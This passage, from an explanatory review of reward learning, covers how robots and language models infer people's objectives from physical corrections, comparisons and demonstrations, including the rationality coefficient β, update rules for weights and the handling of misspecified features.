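According to the third, the probability of a given mistake under the true objective shrinks exponentially as β rises. For a mistake that is 1 unit worse than the best choice, that probability is at most 37% at β = 1 and at most 0.7% at β = 5. A learner that assumes a high β can therefore almost rule out the true objective after a single mistake.

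A low guess for β does less damage partly because the learner plans with the average of the candidate objectives, weighted by their probability. A low β spreads the probability over more candidates. This shrinks the average weights but can leave their proportions roughly right, and the best path depends mainly on the proportions. The simulations are consistent with this explanation, since guessing too low moved the learner's weights further from the true ones but left its regret about the same as with the correct value.

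This advice has limits, because the simulated learner started with no favourite among the objectives and, as Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, they ignored the time and mental effort that feedback takes. Suppose instead that a robot starts with a probability of only 10% for the objective the person actually has. If each correction multiplies the odds by e^β, that objective becomes more likely than not after one correction at β = 5, three at β = 1, five at β = 0.5 and 22 at β = 0.1. Each extra correction takes effort, and the mug stays too high in the meantime.

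Shrunken weights also matter when the robot balances them against a penalty of fixed size, such as one for using energy. A robot that has learned half the true weight on the mug's height may decide that lowering the mug isn't worth a longer route.

Guessing low also doesn't help a learner decide what kind of feedback to ask for, because that depends on how reliable each kind is. Ghosal and colleagues found that a learner gets more information from demonstrations when people are reliable, and from comparisons when they are not. An unreliable person giving a demonstration can end up facing many choices that reveal little, whereas the learner can pick a comparison in which either answer is informative. They simulated people with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for emergency stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for everything overrated the demonstrations and underrated the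 comparisons, and it inferred the objective less well than one that used the correct values to choose what feedback to ask for.

### Biased people and real people

The Boltzmann model assumes that errors are random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared too much about the most intense moment of a path, and some overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups but not for the optimists. For people who were both short-sighted and fixated on intense moments, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with a correct model of both biases.

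Fitting β can fail in two ways. The best-fitting β for optimists varied from one objective to another, so a value fitted on known objectives didn't carry over to the unknown one. For extremely short-sighted people the value did carry over, but every candidate objective explained their behaviour about equally well. In both cases, a learner that knew the bias could do better. Similarly, a learner could do better if it knew that the wrist turns whenever the arm goes down.

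The user study involved seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five objectives, which the screen displayed as points per colour. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the agent take six steps a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. People had unlimited time for the comparisons. The researchers fitted β on four of the objectives and tested the learner on the fifth, repeating this until each objective had been the test, for 35 trials in total.

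| Feedback | Effect of fitting β instead of assuming 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better inference | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No clear difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Much better inference | 0.0001 |

People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so fitting β could improve little. The study supports calibrating β on a difficult interface, but the 35 trials came from only seven people, and the experimenters assigned the objectives in both calibration and testing. It therefore shows that β carries over between assigned objectives on the same interface. People may make different mistakes when they pursue their own objectives, especially if they are still working them out.

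Ghosal and colleagues say the Boltzmann model covers corrections, but they tested only demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. An emergency stop is the closest of these to a physical correction because it interrupts a planned path, but the person chooses only when to halt. Someone who pushes a robot arm also has to control the direction and force of the push, so a β measured on stops or comparisons could easily be too high for pushes.

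### What choices cannot reveal about β

Calibration works because the experimenter knows the objective. Without that knowledge, a learner cannot distinguish a reliable person from one with strong preferences, because the Boltzmann formula uses only the product of β and the weights. For example, it predicts the same choice probabilities for a person with weights of 2 and −1 and a β of 1 as for a person with weights of 4 and −2 and a β of 0.5.

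*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same fact in terms of temperature, which is 1/β. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in reward, so people who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would now do so 75% of the time.

The usual solution is to fix the scale by convention. Ghosal and colleagues rescale every list of weights to length 1, which assumes everyone cares equally strongly overall. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard model for training language models on human comparisons without β, so the learned rewards also reflect people's reliability. Fixing the scale is mostly harmless for a single person giving one type of feedback, because the best behaviour usually depends on the proportions of the weights, not their overall size.

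Someone who answers carelessly will look like someone who doesn't care much, which causes trouble when a system has to weigh people's interests against each other. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses this by estimating each person's rationality coefficient, β, and dividing their weights by it. Yamagata and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, assume that several people share the same preferences. Their method can then estimate how reliable people are relative to one another without calibration. It can't estimate how reliable any of them is in absolute terms. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimates a person's preferences and the size of their errors together, using prior knowledge about their attitude to risk.

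### Whether behaviour can separate wants from flaws

A robot that gets the scale wrong still has the right priorities, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a more serious ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Someone who always tilts the mug while lowering it may like tilted mugs and have perfect control, or dislike them and have a wrist that always turns. They might even want the mug high and level but always do the opposite of what they want.

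The argument has four steps:

1. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. A planner could ignore the reward function altogether and always produce the behaviour that the learner saw.
2. More observation doesn't help. The argument assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. One very short explanation is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at each moment. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.
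4. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to specify each human bias in detail.

Without further assumptions, the learner therefore has no basis for choosing the reasonable explanation. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that a robot in this position risks at least half of the worst possible regret whatever it does.

The first step is a theorem with a one-line proof. The third needs a programming language that can briefly express operations such as "reverse the reward", as ordinary languages can. The fourth is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They support it with experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of human preferences would have to include the size of each such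 effect. They also note that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people change their own judgements when someone argues with them.

Critics reply that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, rather than by a "law" that merely lists everything that happens, because the real laws generate that history from a much shorter description. If wants and biases generate human behaviour, the true explanation might likewise be the shortest, and the strange ones would have to contain it and add something. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of description, so an extra 20 bits would make it about a million times less likely.

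This reply depends on people having something like a reward function and a planner in their heads. If behaviour comes from a tangle of habits and reflexes, the shortest program that produces it may contain neither, and the learner still has its original problem. The reply is also less effective against the reversed explanation, which adds only two minus signs to the true one and so may need very few extra bits.

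Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations, because people routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The two researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

Methods for learning from corrections already rely on such assumptions. The Boltzmann model does not allow β to be negative, which excludes people who reliably do the opposite of what they want. Calibration assumes that people adopt the objective an experimenter gives them and make the same mistakes when pursuing their own. Asking the person whether they meant to tilt the mug can help, but the learner must then assume the answer is honest and accurate. The argument shows that a learner needs assumptions about human error from somewhere other than the corrections,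 but in the mug example those assumptions may still be easy to find.

### What a wrong model of the person costs

Any usable model of human error contains assumptions, and some of them will be wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared learners that knew the bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Some learners that wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person goes for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

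Some of the damage may come from the high β. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 made the results worse, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 made them better. But a lower β only limits the harm. Chan and colleagues found that learners often did much better if they knew which kind of bias a person had, even when they were wrong about its strength.

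They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever speed they preferred. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by going off the road if they wanted to go fast. A learner that was told how far ahead each driver planned started by giving each of four possible objectives a probability of 25%. The probability of the true objective typically rose to about 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead, but hardly rose for those who planned seven.

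Random errors can be informative too. A perfectly reliable person always picks the better of two emails, however small the difference. A person with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 95% of the time if it is better by 3, so their error rate shows how much the difference matters to them. A robot could use this information from physical corrections only if it had an accurate model of how people push. The results also come entirely from simulations, in which the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with each simulated person.

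Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate the model has to be. Their first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model that is almost exactly right can still lead the learner to a badly wrong objective. The proof constructs a person who matches the model everywhere except in tiny regions around the actions in the data. For example, the person might strongly favour pushes very close to 10 centimetres, but only if they hold one particular objective. If the data happen to contain a push of exactly 10 centimetres, that push misleads the learner completely. Real people are unlikely to differ from the model in such a targeted way.

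Their second theorem gives a guarantee under an extra condition:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities it gives to people's actions and the true ones. The condition is that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the weights, and c measures how strongly it curves. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a weight rises, it must not become more likely again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues show that many ordinary biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that does not.

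For the Boltzmann model with weighted features, c is at most β² times the variance, across the choice set, of whichever combination of features varies least. The guarantee is therefore weaker for unreliable people, whose β is low. It disappears if two features always change in proportion, for example if every possible push tilts the mug by one degree for each centimetre it goes down. The learner then cannot determine whether the person cared about height or tilt, however good its noise model is.

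Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship on real behaviour. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the model got closer to human play. This is encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer, so it could not confuse one feature with another.

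### Separate values for people, questions and types of feedback

Much of the recent work on reliability concerns language models, because companies train them on comparisons of responses by many people of varying diligence. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that an annotator considers each comparison carefully with some probability and otherwise chooses at random, and estimates that probability for each annotator. If careful annotators choose the better response 90% of the time, someone who is careful half the time will choose it 70% of the time. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates a similar quality score for ordinary users. It also estimates how the scores vary across users, which helps when a user has made only a few comparisons.

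*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a table for each annotator, which gives the probability of each answer they might give for each possible true preference. Unlike a single score, the table can represent someone who makes the same mistake repeatedly, such as favouring whichever response comes first or never reporting a tie. But the method assumes that every comparison has one true answer, even on controversial topics, so it can wrongly rate an annotator with unusual opinions as unreliable.

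These methods need to know who gave each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical ones, can reliably estimate from anonymous data how much people differ in the strength of their preferences. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer one email, everyone may lean slightly towards it, or 70% may be sure of it and 30% sure of the other. Collecting two answers from each person is enough to solve the problem, because people with firm views will answer related questions consistently.

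That result complicates the interpretation of *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the fixed β in a common training method with a distribution of values learned from comparisons, without using annotators' identities. On a dataset designed to capture diverse values, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat a baseline model in up to 62% of comparisons, compared with 51% with a fixed β. On a more uniform dataset, the version that had done best fell from 69% to 58%. Imai and colleagues suggest that the spread of the learned β values measures how much preferences vary within a dataset. It may, but it also depends on the shape they assume for the distribution, since anonymous answers alone cannot determine the spread. In this training method, β also affects how far the model moves from its starting point, so the gains may not come from a better account of human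 reliability.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability that the person's choice reflects a known cognitive bias, and a higher probability brings β closer to zero. They tested this on questions that tend to trigger biases, with simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly 42% of the time before training, less than 2% after training with the same β for every comparison, and 68% after training with β set for each comparison.

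The fixed values of β that Horter and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 1, all did about equally badly. The scale ambiguity would suggest this, because a β shared by every comparison mostly rescales the rewards. The result depends instead on the ratio of β between answers. If three biased answers conflict with one correct answer to the same question, the correct one outweighs them only if each biased answer has less than a third of its β.

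The method depends on how accurately its judge detects biases. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one point. Because β depends on the answer the person chose, the method also gives less weight to people who disagree with the judge. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but reply that they discount only errors that psychologists have documented over many years. That defence works for questions with a correct answer, like the ones they tested, but an editor who cuts a paragraph that the judge likes may just have different taste.

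Researchers still need to measure values for each type of feedback in people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds simulated noise to ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and other feedback under a common scheme, and calls for human studies to find suitable values for each type. For pushes on a robot arm, such a study could follow Ghosal and colleagues' procedure by giving people a target path and measuring how far their pushes fall short of it. It could also record errors in height and tilt separately, because a single β would combine them.

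## Working out which features the person meant to change

A lower rationality coefficient β makes a robot learn less from every part of a correction. If a person lowers a mug and unintentionally tilts it, the robot has to work out which features the person meant to change so that it can learn from the change in height but not from the tilt.

Losey and colleagues derived two rules for updating the weights and compared them on a real robot arm. One rule treats every change as intended, and the other only the largest. Later methods also use evidence beyond the push itself, such as subsequent pushes or what the person says.

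### Updating every weight

Losey and colleagues call the rule that treats every change as intended *all-at-once* learning. It starts from the likelihood of a corrected path, which depends on how much better that path is than the original under each candidate objective. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, the improvement is θ · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ lists the change in each feature from the robot's path to the corrected one. The rule then follows in four steps:

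1. Before any pushes, the robot has a guess θ₀. It assumes that the true weights lie around this guess in a bell curve with variance α.
2. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of an objective's probability after one push is θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α, plus a constant. The first term favours objectives under which the push was a big improvement. The second counts against objectives far from the first guess.
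3. At the most probable objective, the slope with respect to every weight is zero, so ΔΦ − (θ − θ₀)/α = 0.
4. Rearranging gives θ = θ₀ + α · ΔΦ.

If the robot treats pushes as independent pieces of evidence, each new push adds its own term, and the robot can simply update its latest estimate:

new θ = old θ + α · ΔΦ

Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the change in its feature. The variance α acts as a learning rate, because a larger α means less certainty about the robot's first guess, so the weights move further from it. Adding β to the likelihood would multiply every step by β.

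### Updating one weight at a time

The alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, assumes that the person is trying to change only one feature at any moment. The robot guesses which feature that is and updates only that feature's weight. It makes a new guess at every timestep of contact, so a person can still fix the mug's height and then its angle during one task.

To make the guess, the robot considers what an ideal correction of each feature would look like. If the weight on feature i rose slightly, the robot would replan, and its feature values would shift in some direction Jᵢ. A greater weight on closeness to the table, for example, would lower the path, and might also tilt the mug a little. Someone who wants that weight changed should push the path along Jᵢ, so Losey and colleagues assume:

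P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ · ΔΦ|)

The robot picks the feature for which |Jᵢ · ΔΦ| is largest. The absolute value covers people who want that feature's weight lowered as well as those who want it raised.

Computing Jᵢ during a push takes too long, so Losey and colleagues assume that raising a weight changes only its own feature. Jᵢ then has a single non-zero entry, and |Jᵢ · ΔΦ| is proportional to the size of the change in feature i. The robot therefore updates the weight of whichever feature changed most and leaves the other weights unchanged.

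This shortcut discards the robot's information about side effects. Suppose that raising the weight on closeness by one unit would add 0.8 to closeness and take 0.3 from uprightness, while raising the weight on uprightness by one unit would add 0.4 to uprightness and take 0.3 from closeness. A push then adds 0.15 to closeness and takes 0.20 from uprightness. The full rule scores closeness at 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.18 and uprightness at 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.125. The robot therefore infers that the person wanted the mug lower, because a lower path would tilt it somewhat anyway. With the shortcut, the robot compares only 0.15 with 0.20 and infers that the person wanted the mug tilted.

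The shortcut also depends on units, because a change of 10 centimetres can't be compared directly with one of 27 degrees. Losey and colleagues scale their features to have the same sensitivity, with values between 0 and 1, but the designer's choice of scale can still change what the robot learns. If 10 centimetres counts as 0.20, then 27 degrees is a smaller change on a scale that runs to 180 degrees, where it counts as 0.15, and a larger one on a scale that runs to 90, where it counts as 0.30.

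### Three pushes under each rule

Suppose the person's true weights are 0.5 on closeness to the table and 0.5 on keeping the cup upright. The robot starts with the right weight on uprightness but a weight of 0 on closeness. Each push raises closeness by 0.30 and accidentally lowers uprightness by 0.12. The learning rate is 0.5.

| Weight | Start | After 1 push | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
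| Closeness, either rule | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Uprightness, all-at-once | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Uprightness, one-at-a-time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both robots learn to carry the cup lower. The all-at-once robot also reduces its weight on uprightness by more than a third, so the person may have to correct a fault that the robot didn't have at the start.

Now suppose the person has an awkward grip, and each push raises closeness by only 0.10 but lowers uprightness by 0.25.

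| Weight | Start | After 3 pushes, all-at-once | After 3 pushes, one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Uprightness | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

One-at-a-time learning now does worse, because it learns only from the accidental change. The robot carries the cup as high as before and takes less care to keep it upright. More pushes of the same kind would make this worse.

The rule also ignores the uncertainty in the model behind it. In the first example, the simplified formula gives the two explanations scores of exp(0.30) and exp(0.12). If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person meant to change closeness is only 54%. Multiplying the exponents by a β of 10 would raise this to 86%. In either case, the robot updates the weight on closeness as if that explanation were certain.

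### Simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation of a robot carrying coffee across a flat world. The robot had to learn one weight for closeness to the table, whose true value was 0.5, and another for closeness to the person, whose true value was 0. The simulated person stepped in whenever the robot strayed too far from the desired path. When this person made perfect corrections, the two rules gave the same result.

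The researchers then made the simulated person's corrections noisy, with a tendency to pull the robot towards the person's own body. Over 100 simulations, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The all-at-once robot first learned to come closer to the person, who then had to undo this. One-at-a-time learning can filter out a consistent error like this if the error is smaller than the intended change.

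Twelve people then used both rules on a seven-jointed robot arm carrying a cup. In one task, only the robot's weight on closeness to the table was wrong. In the other, its weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. The results table compares one-at-a-time learning with all-at-once learning.

| Measure | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
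| Match between final and true weights | No clear difference | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Force and time spent pushing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants also said that the one-at-a-time robot was better at updating what they wanted changed (p = 0.03) and that they had less to undo (p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it.

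The worse result for height came in the task where only height needed fixing. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule is most useful when the teaching task is complex. Another possible reason, as in the awkward-grip example, is that the rule discards the height correction whenever a push tilts the cup more than it lowers it.

The study gives good evidence that one-at-a-time learning reduces unintended learning, but weaker evidence that it saves people work. The simulated person had to correct the robot less, whereas the real people pushed about as hard and for about as long under both rules. The experimenters also told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so some may have taken more care to change one feature at a time than people who don't know the rule would.

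### Whether people intend one change at a time

Someone pushing a robot's arm may well attend to one fault at a time, especially since they can correct another a moment later. But the designer chose the features, and people don't necessarily think in those terms. Someone who wants coffee kept off their laptop has one aim, but their push may deliberately change the cup's distance from the laptop, its height and its angle. A robot that learns about one feature at a time would keep only one of these changes.

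The assumption is more obviously false for edited text. The user who made an email's greeting formal and cut a sentence intended both changes and submitted them together, so a rule that kept only the larger change would miss the other.

The number of features also matters, and both studies had only two weights to learn. With 20 features, all-at-once learning could learn from up to 19 accidental changes when a push was meant to alter one feature, but with one-at-a-time learning there would also be 19 chances for an accidental change to exceed the intended one. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks will have more features, some less intuitive than height and angle.

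### When a later push repairs an earlier one

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence, which goes wrong when one push makes sense only together with the next. In the main example from Li, Canberk and their co-authors, two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong spot. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right spot squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will infer that the person doesn't mind what happens to the bag.

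Their method scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate objective:

D(θ) = Σ dᴷ⁻ᵏ · R(ξₖ) − γ · Σ ‖aₖ‖²

Here ξₖ is the path after push k, aₖ is the push, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The number d gives earlier paths less weight than later ones, but they still count because people avoid crushing the groceries even briefly.

The robot then compares this score with the best score that someone with the same objective could have achieved:

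P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(highest possible D(θ))

This comparison lets the robot discount the squeeze. Suppose someone who cares about the bag's shape could not have done better than the pushes the robot saw, while someone who doesn't care could have scored 0.5 more by using both pushes to get closer to the goal. The pushes then favour the objective that includes the bag's shape by e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. The squeeze no longer counts as evidence of indifference, because even a person who minded it could not have avoided it.

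Nine people corrected a real pair of robot arms, five times each, and the robot had to choose among three possible objectives. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections and 53% when it compared only the first and last paths. When it treated each push separately, it chose correctly 31% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In a browser-based task with 15 people, comparing the first and last paths worked about as well as using the whole sequence when people steered one robot, but much less well when they steered two.

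These results show how badly a learner can go wrong by ignoring the connection between pushes, but the researchers chose a task in which no single push could be right. The method also has to search in advance for the best sequence under each candidate objective, which is practical for three candidates but much harder when the weights can take any value.

### Reshaping the update rule

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) object in *StROL* that one-at-a-time learning is slow because the robot learns about only one weight at each step. They instead train a correction to the update rule so that the rule copes with the kinds of error people are likely to make.

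They start by asking when an update brings the robot closer to the truth. Let e be the gap between the true weights and the robot's estimate, and let s be the step the robot takes after a push. The gap shrinks if:

‖s‖² < 2 · (e · s)

The step must therefore point roughly towards the true weights without overshooting too far. If a single weight is 0.4 too low, any increase of less than 0.8 brings it closer to its true value.

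In the earlier example with an intended change of 0.30, each all-at-once step adds 0.15 to the weight on closeness and subtracts 0.06 from the weight on uprightness. The first three steps shrink the gap from 0.50 to 0.36, then 0.23, then 0.19. A fourth step would widen it to 0.26, because the weight on closeness would overshoot while the weight on uprightness kept falling. On a real robot arm, overshooting can make the arm swing between avoiding an object and approaching it as the person keeps pushing.

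StROL adds the output of a neural network to the ordinary update. Before anyone uses the robot, designers train the network on simulated people whose objectives come from a list of likely ones and whose pushes contain random errors. Training adjusts the network so that as many pushes as possible satisfy the condition. For example, if people usually want the robot either to avoid a laptop or to ignore it, the network responds to an ambiguous push by moving the weight towards the value for one of those two objectives instead of leaving it in between.

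In simulations of a robot arm, the network trained on people whose noise was 25% of the largest possible push, with no consistent bias. StROL still beat one-at-a-time learning and the unmodified update rule when the researchers raised both noise and bias to 50%. When people's objectives were not on the expected list, StROL did only about as well as those methods.

Mehta and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm three tasks that involved carrying a cup around a plate and a pitcher. The arm ended up closer to the behaviour they were teaching when it used StROL than when it used one-at-a-time learning, and they spent less time correcting it. StROL also beat a method that ignores pushes its features cannot explain. With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections.

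This advantage comes partly from information the other robots lacked, since the list of likely objectives included two of the three tasks. The same information can work against people with unusual wishes, because the network shifts their intended changes towards something more common. Mehta and colleagues limit the network's output so that it can't outweigh the original rule. They warn that without a limit, people might be unable to teach anything the designers had not expected.

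### Saying what the push was for

A person can often settle the question by speaking. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a physical correction with a remark made at the same time, such as "Stay away from the cones!" A language model reads the remark along with the changes in the features and marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. A second request to a language model produces a suggested shift μ for each relevant weight and a confidence in that suggestion. The robot then updates each weight:

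new θᵢ = old θᵢ + (v · σ² · ΔΦᵢ + v · μᵢ) / (v + σ²)

The number v is large for relevant features and tiny for irrelevant ones, and σ² is small when the language model is confident. If the model has no confidence, σ² is very large and the step reduces to v · ΔΦᵢ, which is the all-at-once rule with a separate learning rate for each feature.

Suppose someone says "closer to the table" during the push that adds 0.30 to closeness and takes 0.12 from uprightness. Let v be 0.5 for closeness and 0.005 for uprightness, and let σ² be 0.5. If the model suggests raising the closeness weight by 0.4 and suggests nothing for uprightness, the closeness weight rises by 0.275 and the uprightness weight falls by only 0.0006, compared with 0.06 under all-at-once learning. The remark almost entirely removes the accidental change to the uprightness weight, and would do so even if the tilt had been larger than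 the drop.

Knowing which features matter is not always enough. In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 when the robot used pushes alone, 0.100 when it also used marks showing which features were relevant, and 0.044 when it used the suggested shifts as well. The marks helped more in a simulated road scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, where the three errors were 0.59, 0.30 and 0.08.

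Real people's remarks were less direct than the simulated ones, which were mostly about the features themselves. In a driving simulator, 15 people without relevant expertise said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any single feature. The full method still learned more accurately than either a version that used only pushes (p = 0.04) or one that left the push out of the final update (p = 0.02). One participant said "stay away" while accidentally moving towards the obstacle, and the remark kept the robot from learning the wrong lesson. Abi Nader and colleagues did not measure how often the method handles such contradictions correctly, and the method relies on the language model's confidence being reasonably accurate.

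### How well language models pick the relevant features

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a robot handing over a mug. The robot learned from demonstrations paired with instructions, and a language model marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene mattered.

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model marked |
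|---|---|---|
| Clear, such as "Stay away from the laptop" | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model | 71% | 88% |

The model mostly erred by including things that didn't matter, which can let incidental changes through but rarely discards intended ones. To clarify an instruction, a language model compared the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points and inferred what the person was avoiding or seeking. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76% of the time, but the test covered only six simple preferences. A physical correction allows a similar comparison because the robot's original plan is always available.

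Hwang and colleagues also compared two ways of using the marks. One deleted every number marked irrelevant. The other kept all the numbers but penalised the learned reward for depending on the irrelevant ones. When the marks came from the language model, deletion worked poorly because the learner could never recover a relevant number that the model had missed. The penalty was more robust, and with it the learner needed on average up to 4.7 times less data than one that received the instruction without marks. Like deletion, one-at-a-time learning gives the features it rejects no influence, so the same weakness may explain some of its trouble with large side effects.

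### Preferences nobody mentions

People often don't state their reasons. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for pairs of scenes in which a person gave the same instruction but behaved differently. For example, someone steers a robot across a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The researchers give a language model both scenes and ask what hidden preference could explain the difference, such as a wish to avoid electronics. If the model spreads its probability over many explanations, the robot asks the person.

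In simulation, the method tended to beat one that relied on the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant for only four of nine preferences. A four-legged Spot robot that had seen a person avoid a drill also avoided a laptop. In a 12-person study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food, robots did better when they asked than when they guessed. Participants found stating a preference in words much less effortful and frustrating than editing a list of features. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks a more specific question, naming the feature it is unsure about before requesting new demonstrations.

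*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method in which a language model edits the list of features itself after a spoken or typed correction. The model can add a missing feature, remove an irrelevant one, or make a narrow one more general. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the robot may learn to keep coffee away from all electronics and to ignore a nearby bowl.

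On seven simulated combinations of faults in the feature list, this method scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is ideal behaviour. A method that could only remove features scored between 0.43 and 1.00. The method from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which in this comparison could only add features, scored between 0.59 and 1.00. Over a series of corrections, the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve participants rated this method as more robust to unintended consequences than the one that only added features (p = 0.047), but its advantage over the one that only removed them was marginal (p = 0.074).

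Generalising from the laptop to all electronics is useful only if the person would agree; otherwise it is over-updating. The experiments were a weak test of this risk because the researchers chose widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a lit candle away from tissues. They acknowledge that the language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone who wants their coffee kept away from the laptop but within reach of their phone would have to correct the robot again.

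## Corrections the learner cannot explain

Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a mug of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm sideways so that the mug goes around the laptop. The robot has features for the mug's height above the table and its tilt, but none for its distance from the laptop, so no choice of weights can express what the person wants. This is *misspecification*, where no objective the learner can represent matches the person's.

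The push was deliberate, but the robot cannot represent its purpose. It registers only that the mug ended up a little lower, because the arm dipped as it swung aside. If the robot treats the push as noise, it learns nothing and heads for the laptop again on the next trip. If it interprets the push as a correction to height, it learns to carry mugs low, which nobody requested. Keeping track of uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this, because Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the objectives the robot already considers, and the one that best fits the push gains probability even when all of them are wrong.

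### A low β for every objective

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues' *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* introduced a way to detect the problem, and their *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* extended it. Their robot infers both the objective and the rationality coefficient β from the correction, rather than using a β fixed in advance. It assigns a probability to every combination of β and the objective's weights θ, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

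If a push makes sense under some objective, the robot assigns more probability to that objective paired with a high β. If the push is a poor choice under every objective, the robot assigns more probability to low values of β, because a low β means that people often choose badly. When the most likely β falls below a threshold for every objective, the robot can flag the push as one it cannot explain. The researchers call β, used in this way, *situational confidence*. The robot also becomes cautious without any extra rule, because it learns little about the weights from a push when β is low.

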